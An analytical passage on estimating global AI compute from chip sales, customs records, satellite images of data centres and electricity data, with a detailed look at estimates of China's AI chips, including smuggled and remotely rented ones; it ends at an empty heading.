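Companies stockpile components too. In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion of HBM went somewhere other than the four American designers. This fits reports that Chinese companies were buying ahead of American export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent Chinese companies 7 million stacks in December alone, enough for 1.75 million Huawei Ascend 910Bs, which use four each. In the next quarter, the amount going elsewhere fell to about $940 million.

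Even a chip that sells immediately may not start running until five to eight months after TSMC begins packaging it. Packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale, and installation may take three to six months after it. If the stock of chips triples in a year, as it did in 2025, 37% to 52% of the chips that have entered packaging are not yet running. A lack of electricity can add to the delay. Amazon is storing billions of dollars' worth of server racks without power, according to the news digest seldon.report's *The Undercurrent, Week 43* (2026).

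### What customs records show

The AI boom is now large enough to show up in national trade totals, but it is harder to identify the AI chips within them. Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up a third of that, according to *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026).

AI chips, like mining machines, have no customs code of their own. A bare chip can fall under 8542.31, which covers processors of all kinds, including those in phones and cars. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports under that code at $304 billion in 2023, when Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was only about $39 billion. The code changes once a manufacturer mounts the chip on a board or builds it into a server.

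The Federal Reserve's February 2026 note *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up world imports under three customs codes for servers, graphics processors and parts. These imports rose from an average of $23 billion a month in 2022 to $50 billion in July 2025. According to the note, the codes include products unrelated to AI and miss some AI products that fall under other codes. The great majority of the 2022 trade must have been ordinary computer equipment, because Nvidia's AI computing revenue was then under $1 billion a month.

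Growth in trade is more informative than its level, so customs records can confirm a boom even when they give a poor count of the chips. If ordinary trade had stayed at $23 billion, AI would account for the other $27 billion in July 2025. Epoch AI found that American net imports under two of the codes had closely tracked the growth in Nvidia's revenue from American customers since mid-2023.

The exporting and importing countries may also record the same shipment under different codes. The table totals the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for trade from Taiwan to the United States between January and July 2025.

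| Code | Broad description | US record of imports | Taiwan's record of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units, including servers | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Total | | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

The countries' totals agree to within 4%, but their figures for code 8471.80 differ by a factor of almost four, so an estimate based on that code alone would depend heavily on which country's records the analyst used.

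Price changes also make customs values harder to use as a check on the count. China's chip exports nearly doubled in value to $177 billion in the first half of 2026, but *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (James, 2026) attributes part of the rise to higher memory prices. The average exported chip was worth about a dollar.

### Where the chips end up

Chips often cross several borders before anyone uses them. The United States exports more chips to South Korea than it imports from there, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), even though South Korea is one of the world's most important chipmakers. Korean memory bound for an American data centre usually goes to Taiwan first and arrives as part of a Taiwanese chip or server.

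Re-exports can also lead to double counting, because a chip shipped through one country to another appears in both countries' imports. Mexico sends many servers on to the United States, and its imports under the Federal Reserve's three codes rose from about $1 billion a month at the start of 2024 to $3.5 billion in July 2025. Hong Kong, the largest importer of processors in 2023, also re-exports many of them.

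Comparing the importing and exporting countries' records can reveal a trade route that one country's records miss. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but the American and Taiwanese records show that misclassification can also create gaps of billions of dollars in a single customs code.

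In October 2026, Epoch AI published a dataset that uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so those in use elsewhere must have crossed a border. The researchers add chips that countries make for themselves, which matters mainly for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises these estimates, reporting that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

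The American share is still rising, and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips, according to the same article, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

The Federal Reserve note includes another estimate by country, from Epoch AI's list of known AI supercomputers. In July 2025 the United States had 69% of the listed capacity and China had 18%. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute, and its Chinese total is a lower bound, so the list is better evidence for the American figure than for the Chinese one.

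### How independent are these checks?

Epoch AI's component dataset takes its chip counts from the AI Chip Sales database, so its estimates of how much packaging each designer used cannot independently confirm those counts. The independent evidence comes from TSMC's reported capacity and the memory makers' revenue. If the four designers' estimated sales used 87% of the packaging capacity in 2025, their real output could not have been more than about 15% above the estimate, provided the figures for capacity and packages per wafer are right.

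This check would have missed both large errors that company disclosures revealed. Raising the Blackwell count to match Nvidia's would have brought packaging use to roughly 94% of capacity. Amazon's chips used about 7% of capacity, so even doubling their number would have left the total below 100%.

Analysts' wafer estimates look more independent, and several are close to Epoch AI's. For example, JP Morgan estimated AMD's 2025 use at 52,000 wafers, and Epoch AI estimated it at 55,000. But JP Morgan does not publish its method, and it may also have worked backwards from revenue. De Vries-Gao raises the same concern about analysts' private models and recommends comparing several of them, but this helps only if they don't all start from the same financial accounts.

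Customs records are more independent, because traders file them with governments in different countries. They are better for estimating each country's share than the world total. If an analyst assumes a price 20% too high for every chip, the total will be too low, but the shares will not change.

The shares change if countries buy different models. A dollar spent on B200s buys more than five times as many H100e as a dollar spent on H20s. Customs codes do not distinguish between the two, so an analyst has to get the mix from another source. For most chips, the best public source is the same sales data that the analyst would be using customs records to check.

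## What do electricity use and satellite images reveal?

Customs records cover AI chips only up to the border, but the chips still need electricity in a data centre, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Removing the heat takes rows of large machines, which usually stand outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph them. Analysts can work out roughly how many chips are inside a building from the power it can handle, whereas for Bitcoin they start from the hashrate and work out the electricity.

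### Finding a data centre

Epoch AI keeps an open dataset of large AI data centres, which now covers 96 sites. Epoch finds most of them through company announcements, news stories and other databases. For example, its researchers learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it as Amazon's because they looked like the company's data centres in Indiana.

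From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, but it has distinctive equipment around it: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation, the yard of electrical gear that connects the site to the grid. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres across, are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Counting the fans requires commercial images with pixels about 30 centimetres across.

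Air-quality permits offer another way to estimate the power of American data centres. Owners need these permits because backup generators usually burn diesel, and the applications list the generators and their power. The generators often have to carry the whole site in a power cut, so their total capacity gives an estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that this works less well at the largest AI sites, which increasingly have backup for only part of their load. Plans also change after companies file them, and in many places the documents aren't online.

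### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, using a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of products. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and IT overhead)

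The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity rather than the average over a period. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence. The last overhead covers everything else in the computer room, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. For a Blackwell system it is about 1.74, so a chip rated at 1.2 kilowatts (kW) needs about 2.1 kW of IT power.

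Suppose an image shows 40 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.15. The IT power is 60 / 1.15, or 52 MW, enough for 25,000 Blackwell chips, which amount to about 62,000 H100e. But a building that looks the same from space might instead contain 36,000 H100s, which need about 1.45 kW each including their share of the server and network.

Real plans also change in this way. insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (July 2024) described buildings in Abilene, Texas, that would each hold up to 100,000 GPUs. By March 2025, Crusoe was planning up to 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s per building.

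If nobody has disclosed a site's chip type, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the chips that the chip ownership data shows it was buying about three months earlier. The estimate of the site's computing capacity therefore often depends on sales figures, although the estimate of its power is largely independent of them.

### Stargate Abilene

The Abilene site is now the best-documented test of the method. OpenAI uses it, Oracle owns the chips, and the data-centre company Crusoe built its eight buildings. Epoch AI had six estimates of one building's total power, based on evidence such as the cooling units, the chips and the company's own reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

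Dividing 147 MW by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, and dividing that by 2.1 kW per chip gives 50,000 chips. The lowest of the six estimates would give 47,000 chips and the highest 65,000.

These figures agree closely with the developer's. Crusoe (2025) announced 1.2 gigawatts (GW) for the eight buildings, or 150 MW each, and up to 50,000 GB200s per building. This agreement is a weak test because Epoch AI used Crusoe's disclosures when it chose its estimate.

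Oracle's later announcements provide better evidence. Oracle said in June 2026, in *From the Q4 earnings call*, that it had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity. By September the figure was 75%, and Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk as saying that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs there in the quarter. If those GPUs account for the 33-point increase, the whole campus holds about 397,000, or 49,600 per building. The two periods don't match exactly, since the June call came shortly after the quarter began, but an error of a few weeks would not change the result much. Magouyrk also gave the capacity of six buildings as 618 MW, or 103 MW each, which is within 2% of the 105 MW above.

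An earlier count also fits. Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure* reports that Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200s by the time Oracle reported results for the quarter to November 2025, when two buildings were complete or nearly complete.

Estimates of when a data center began operating are less reliable than estimates of its size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the third and fourth buildings began operating around 23 May 2026, bringing the site to 412 MW of IT power, but Oracle's 42% figure for June implies only about 346 MW. From outside, a finished building looks much the same whether or not its chips are installed and working, so Epoch AI also uses clues such as the number of cars parked next to it.

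Forecasts have been further off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted when several sites would reach 1 GW of total power, including Amazon's New Carlisle campus in January 2026 and Abilene in July. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) puts New Carlisle's date in March, based on Cleanview's own satellite analysis. Epoch AI's current timeline has Abilene passing 1 GW around the start of November.

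### How large are the errors?

In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, and estimated that they could support 200 MW. A few weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* had counted 119 chillers and estimated roughly the same power, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX later reported in a filing that the site's first cluster had approximately 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the servers alone, which makes the total IT power 239 MW. On that reading, Epoch AI's chiller-based estimate was 16% too low, or 5% too low if the 210 MW covers all the IT equipment.

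The closest match is at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by standard conversions, so the model's error is less than 1%.

But the permit confirms only how much heat the towers can remove. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power per building, less than half the cooling capacity in that check. Estimating IT power from cooling capacity takes further judgements, such as how much of the cooling is spare.

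At the sites where Epoch AI had another figure to compare against, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The largest error was bigger before the researchers tuned the model using the same reference data, so this range probably understates the model's error. More broadly, they judge that 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW, with one site in five falling outside it.

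Random errors partly cancel when analysts add up many sites. If 96 equally large sites had independent errors of this size, the error in their total power would be only about 3%. The actual error could be larger because the sites vary a lot in size and their estimates come from the same model, so a mistake in the model could push many estimates in the same direction.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers outside for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. A fan on a cooling tower counts for much more in the model than a similar fan that only blows air, because evaporating water carries away a lot of heat. Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was far too much for a building of that size, but an estimate of twice the true value might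 have looked plausible.

### How much of the world's AI compute is on the list?

Epoch AI's data centre dataset started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. It now covers an estimated 46% of installed capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because both the capacity at the listed sites and the worldwide capacity are uncertain. The worldwide figure comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, so adding up the data centres can't confirm the sales total.

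Some of the missing capacity is probably in the many data centres below 100 MW, which attract less news and are harder to recognise. Epoch AI's cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside. Amazon builds so much that this gap is significant. Its New Carlisle campus has 1,037 MW of IT power, more than any other site on the list.

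A complete map would still not show who uses the chips or from which country, since many of the systems listed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) can be used remotely through cloud services. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic, one of its competitors, and with the coding company Cursor. Satellite images could not have shown that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, which we know because Magouyrk said so.

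### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Where companies disclose less, estimates rely more on satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. That left four buildings that appeared complete, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

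The researchers then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans have coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were spinning. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Three buildings showed signs of operation, and the fourth should start up in December 2026.

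The 286 MW is an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. This gives about 216 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three in operation. The district-wide average may not apply to Huawei's best AI buildings, and if all their racks were full, the estimate would be about a quarter too low.

To estimate the number of chips from the power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They checked this against Huawei's estimated sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs available by August. That makes the estimate plausible, but half or twice as many chips would also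 have been possible.

Even at the top of the interval, Horinger has far less computing capacity than Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100e. Horinger has 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2 but only 7% as much computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Each megawatt at Horinger supports about 480 H100e, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. An analyst who estimated capacity from megawatts and assumed both sites used the same chips would overestimate Horinger's capacity by a factor of 2.6.

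### What can satellites monitor?

In late 2024, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type they are and how much power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by an analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's dataset, is a partial reply. It accepts that satellite images cannot show chips, but argues that they can be used to check what companies say about their buildings.

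One of its two case studies is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. But a satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images also made the original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025 look unrealistic, and Khazna later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

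The other case is Colossus, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, where the company generated its own electricity with gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It later got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

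This was monitoring in the full sense, because there was a numerical limit on turbines, outsiders could count them, and they noticed a breach. But the turbines were easy to count because they were as big as lorries and stood outdoors. The same study also used the size of a new substation to estimate its power at about 150 MW. The estimate was correct but less impressive, because the local utility had announced that figure months before the image was taken.

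Neither case study resolves Heim and Pilz's doubt about chips, but Epoch AI's results partly address it. Analysts can now often estimate a site's power capacity well enough to be useful, and their chip counts for Abilene and Colossus 2 were about right, though the companies had said which chips they were installing at both sites. At Horinger, where Epoch AI had to infer the mix of chips from sales, the range of the estimate was much wider.

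Actual power consumption is also hard to see. Moving fans show that a building is running, but not whether it is at 30% or 90% of capacity. Thermal cameras may help. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that can pick out heat sources 3.5 metres across. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says such images can show which parts of a site, and which substations and cooling systems, are under load.

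### Why national electricity statistics can't isolate AI

National statistics on data centres' electricity use don't show AI's share, because a meter at the edge of a data centre measures AI computers together with those that handle email, bank payments, video and company records. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected data centres' total use to grow from 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, to about 945 TWh by 2030, according to figures reproduced in Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024*.

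Separating AI's electricity use from the rest requires an estimate of AI's share from another source, and existing estimates are too rough. Epoch AI's 96 sites have a total facility capacity of 19.6 GW and typically use 60% to 80% of it, or 103 to 137 TWh a year. If these sites have 46% of the world's AI compute and the rest is equally efficient, AI uses roughly 220 to 300 TWh a year. Including the full uncertainty in the sites' share of compute widens the range to between 130 and 460 TWh. The upper end is more than the IEA's figure for all data centres worldwide in 2024.

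National figures for data centres' electricity use are approximate. The Federation of American Scientists puts their current share of American electricity at 4% to 5%. The United States uses about 4,200 TWh a year, so the one-point range is 42 TWh, enough for about six sites the size of Abilene, which would together hold around 6 million H100e.

Some of the electricity may not pass through a utility's meters. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so a count of grid electricity in Tennessee would miss that power.

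Even a perfect figure for AI's electricity use would not give its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power is therefore growing 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so each megawatt at the largest sites supports about 40% more computing every year.

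### Mines that became AI data centres

A power connection doesn't show what the electricity is used for, and several companies have switched theirs from cryptocurrency mining to AI. Crusoe began in 2018 by using waste gas from oilfields to mine bitcoin. It broke ground on its first AI data centre in June 2024 and announced the sale of its mining business in March 2025. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* notes that other companies involved in the Abilene project, including CoreWeave, also started in cryptocurrency mining.

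Core Scientific, one of the largest American Bitcoin miners, is converting a mine in Denton, Texas. The site will have 394 MW, and Lockwood's *AI datacenters* reports that CoreWeave is leasing at least 70 MW of it. Modern mining machines that use 15 joules per terahash would produce about 4.7 EH/s from 70 MW of IT power. The same power would run about 33,000 Blackwell chips, or 83,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger.

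Converting a cryptocurrency mine for AI means changing the building, since AI chips need more elaborate cooling and usually backup power, and satellite images may show that work in progress. Heat alone doesn't distinguish an AI data centre from a mine. A cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, was glowing with waste heat in a picture that, according to Payload, SatVu used to promote thermal imaging to people who wanted to know when data centres come online.

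Converting a mine to AI can also distort the statistics, because the IEA's data-centre total excludes mining and so can rise even if nobody uses more electricity. Bitcoin's hashrate should fall at the same time, but losing 4.7 EH/s would lower it by less than 0.5%, well within the random error of a two-week estimate.

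## How well can AI compute in China be counted?

China is the hardest place to count AI compute from outside. Huawei doesn't publish chip counts, smugglers try not to leave records, and some of the chips that Chinese companies use are in other countries. In 2026, two writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk made separate estimates. Aqib Zakaria added up chips, while Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing that China's AI services need. They compared their work only after both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, roughly a seventh of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world.

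### Adding up the chips

Zakaria's count has four parts. The range for the total is a 90% interval.

| Where the chips come from | H100e | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
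| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and made special models for Chinese customers. About 1.5 million H20s account for nearly half of the imported H100e. The older A100 is harder to count because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share.

Huawei's 1.25 million Ascend chips provide 78% of the Chinese-made capacity. Nine smaller designers sold almost as many chips, about 1.2 million, but most of these are slow, so they add only 204,000 H100e. Some of their sales figures stop in mid-2025. Several of these companies plan to go public, and their prospectuses could show more clearly how many chips they ship. Zakaria considers it an open question whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds.

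The interval for the total seems to come from adding the four lower ends, which gives 1.75 million, and the four upper ends, which gives 4.8 million. That would be correct if all four errors always went in the same direction. If they were independent, the interval would be narrower, at about 2.2 million to 4 million. The wider interval may still be the better guide, because Zakaria is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

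### Smuggled chips

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria used that estimate for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The simulation's median was 240,000 H100e, but news of one alleged scheme worth $2.6 billion raised it by 30%, to 312,000.

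Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total, 660,000 H100e up to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines evidence about chips leaving the legitimate supply chain with evidence about the market for them inside China. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two kinds of evidence should lead to about the same total.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI adds up the cases that prosecutors or journalists have publicly alleged, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this. For one, based on an indictment, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the chips reached China. For the other, based on press reports, it assumes anywhere from none to all. Taking the midpoint for each reduces the total to about 191,000 H100e, and a further 20% discount for inaccurate reporting reduces it to about 153,000.

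The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's central value is about 25%:

153,000 / 0.25 = 612,000 H100e

This is a simplified version. The full simulation has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. The main text of the report gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the rate, though a note gives 10% to 60%. In the simplified version, a rate of 10% leads to 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80% to 191,000. That range is almost as wide as the published interval, so nearly all of the uncertainty about diversion could come from the detection rate.

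The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, give roughly 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes sellers handle only about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000.

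The width of the resale range depends on how strongly sellers' sales are correlated. If every seller sold the same unknown number of chips, that alone could make the total vary by a factor of 59. If their sales were unrelated, high and low sales would mostly cancel out and the range would be unrealistically narrow. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which sales can be high or low across the whole market but also differ between sellers. Its estimate for both years together is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

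Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model. A very high draw from one is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other, so the result has a narrower range than either model. Averaging is reasonable if the models are independent measurements of the same total, but some cases appear in both, and Epoch AI cannot tell how far others overlap. Picking one model at random for each draw would be more cautious and would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

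The table compares Epoch AI's results with the earlier estimates from CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025. The 90% intervals are in brackets.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
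| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For both years, Epoch AI's figure in H100e is 54% higher. The difference comes partly from the number of chips and partly from the mix of chip models. Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers, compared with about 67% for CNAS, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The table also shows that ChinaTalk made a small error by counting CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, even though about a third of them were probably slower A100s.

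Each median falls inside the other estimate's interval, but that is weak evidence of agreement when the top of one interval is 45 times the bottom. The estimates also share inputs, since Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's figures for sellers and their sales, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result.

Direct evidence covers only a tiny part of chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit research group, searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips, or 0.1% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly too low. More searches like these can prove that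 smuggling happens, but estimating the total also requires knowing what share of the smuggled chips the searches find.

### Chips rented abroad

The largest part of ChinaTalk's count is computing that Chinese companies rent remotely, mostly in Southeast Asia. These rentals were legal under American law as of May 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so the customers had less reason to hide than smugglers do. But cloud companies seldom disclose who rents their chips, and none of the four major American providers would tell Zakaria how much of their compute served Chinese firms.

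A few deals are public. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes a larger deployment through a company called Aolani Cloud. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals total about 128,000 H100e, an eighth of Zakaria's median for remote access. To estimate the rest, Zakaria gave a range for each of several other projects, most importantly a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. He then applied a multiplier for undiscovered deals.

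*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) tries to set an upper and a lower limit on that amount. The upper limit starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Removing what the leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the unidentified owners lowers the final upper limit to 9 million. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

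Chinese companies would reach the upper limit only if they rented every available chip that the American developers did not, leaving none for other customers, such as banks, universities and start-ups. King thinks the real figure is probably close to 670,000, if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is not far above that, but the two estimates rely on much of the same reporting. Counting the world's chips more accurately would hardly reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is about who the customers are.

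### Working back from demand

Corvino's estimate avoids the problem of finding the chips by starting with the work they do. ChinaTalk published the calculation the day after Zakaria's:

(237,000 / 0.55 + 128,000) / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 237,000 figure is the number of H100e needed to handle all of China's inference if they ran around the clock. Corvino assumes that inference chips are busy 55% of the time on average, because demand drops at night and companies keep spare capacity for busy periods. Dividing by 0.55 gives 431,000 H100e. Training adds 128,000. Corvino then divides the total by 0.2, assuming that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any given moment and the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve.

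The largest single part of Corvino's estimate for inference is 50,000 H100e for Chinese businesses. Corvino began with OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Together that is at least 290 trillion tokens, which would keep 41,000 H100e busy all year at 800,000 tokens per H100e per hour. Corvino then added a rough allowance for other American providers and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of that total. This implies American demand of 125,000 H100e, two thirds of which comes from the allowance.

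Corvino's estimate for training starts from DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model whose developer disclosed a run of 2.788 million chip-hours. Corvino increased this by half, assuming that Chinese companies understate their computing, and estimated how many runs of various sizes China's companies and state laboratories carry out. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A cluster that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so this much training would require about 128,000 H100e.

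The final total is very sensitive to the two utilisation figures. Corvino considers 40% to 70% plausible for inference chips and 10% to 30% for the whole fleet. The table shows the resulting totals in millions of H100e.

| Inference chips busy | 10% of fleet in use | 20% of fleet in use | 30% of fleet in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 55% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

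With the inference figure fixed at 55%, Corvino's method gives a total of 1.9 million to 5.6 million chips. That range would have fit a count by Zakaria of either two million or five million, so the close match between their central estimates is weak confirmation, even though they worked separately.

The last division also counts some idle chips twice. Corvino defines fleet utilisation as the share of chips operating at a given moment, but the 559,000 H100e divided by 20% already includes idle inference chips and training chips between runs. The 298 million H100e-hours of training, spread over a full year, would keep about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000 running chips, which is under 10% of 2.8 million. Dividing 271,000 by 20% would give a fleet of only 1.4 million.

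The formula would be right if 20% meant the share of chips that have entered service. But then four out of five Chinese chips would still be in warehouses, in transit or otherwise out of service. Epoch AI's figures suggest that 60% to 80% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were running.

The two estimates may not cover the same chips. Corvino's fleet consists of chips China has bought, while Zakaria's 2.8 million includes about a million that Chinese firms access remotely. Without those, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million, close to what Corvino's method gives with 30% of the fleet in use.

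Better utilisation data would help, but the published figures measure other things. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official utilisation rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide, but this covers all kinds of computing and the announcement doesn't define utilisation. In Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace, 17.7% of the GPUs handled only 1.35% of the requests, according to researchers quoted in *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. Both figures could be accurate, because a company can assign a chip to a model that hardly anyone uses. Using 71.4% in Corvino's last step would reduce the total to 0.8 million H100e.

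### The official figures

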